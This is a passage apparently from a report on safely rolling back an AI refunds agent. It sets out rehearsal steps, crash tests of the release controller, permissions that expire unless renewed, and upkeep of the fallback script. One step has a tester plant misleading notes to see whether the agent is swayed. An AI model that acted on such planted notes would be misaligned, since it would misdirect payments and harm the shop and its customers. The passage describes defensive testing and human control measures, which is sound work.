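Lonkar argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, not an instruction to put the old prompt back. The recovery package should include the previous configuration, the matching versions of the tools, the routing settings and any steps needed to convert the memory. The shop can test all of this in the sandbox before the agent pays its first customer:

1. Run the script with the other agents and save the results of a fixed set of cases.
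2. Add the refunds agent and run 200 cases, including some wrong payments and misleading notes planted by the tester.
3. Stop the agent while several cases are unfinished and at least one payment has timed out.
4. Revoke its credentials, restore the router's old description and send the unfinished cases to staff.
5. Carry out the compensating actions and clean the shared memory.
6. Run the fixed set again and compare the results with those from step 1.

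The removal succeeds if the old credentials no longer work, every payment in the ledger belongs to a known case, every unfinished case has somebody responsible for it, and the planted notes no longer affect any agent. Step 6 needs repeated runs from before the release as a baseline, as in the earlier tests. The tester should also time the procedure. If it takes two hours and the agent can pay £1,500 a day, the shop can estimate what it could lose in that time.

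A second rehearsal should crash the software that controls the release. *ICAN-DEPLOY* explains that a simple controller might mark the release as failed but leave the new version active. Its own controller restores the old version whenever an error interrupts the release, and the paper's tests on a simulated arm include 50 deliberate crashes. But error-handling code can't run if the machine loses power, so the shop could give the refunds agent permission to pay that expires after ten minutes unless the controller renews it. When the permission expires, the router switches back to the script.

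The script also has to remain usable. Suppose the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14 after the agent takes over, and nobody updates the script. A rollback six months later would bring back a system that pays refunds under the old rules. The shop can keep the script up to date and run its regression tests every month, or it can retire the script on a set date and make the staff the fallback. If it relies on the staff, it would need to know beforehand how many of the 2,000 weekly refunds they could handle.
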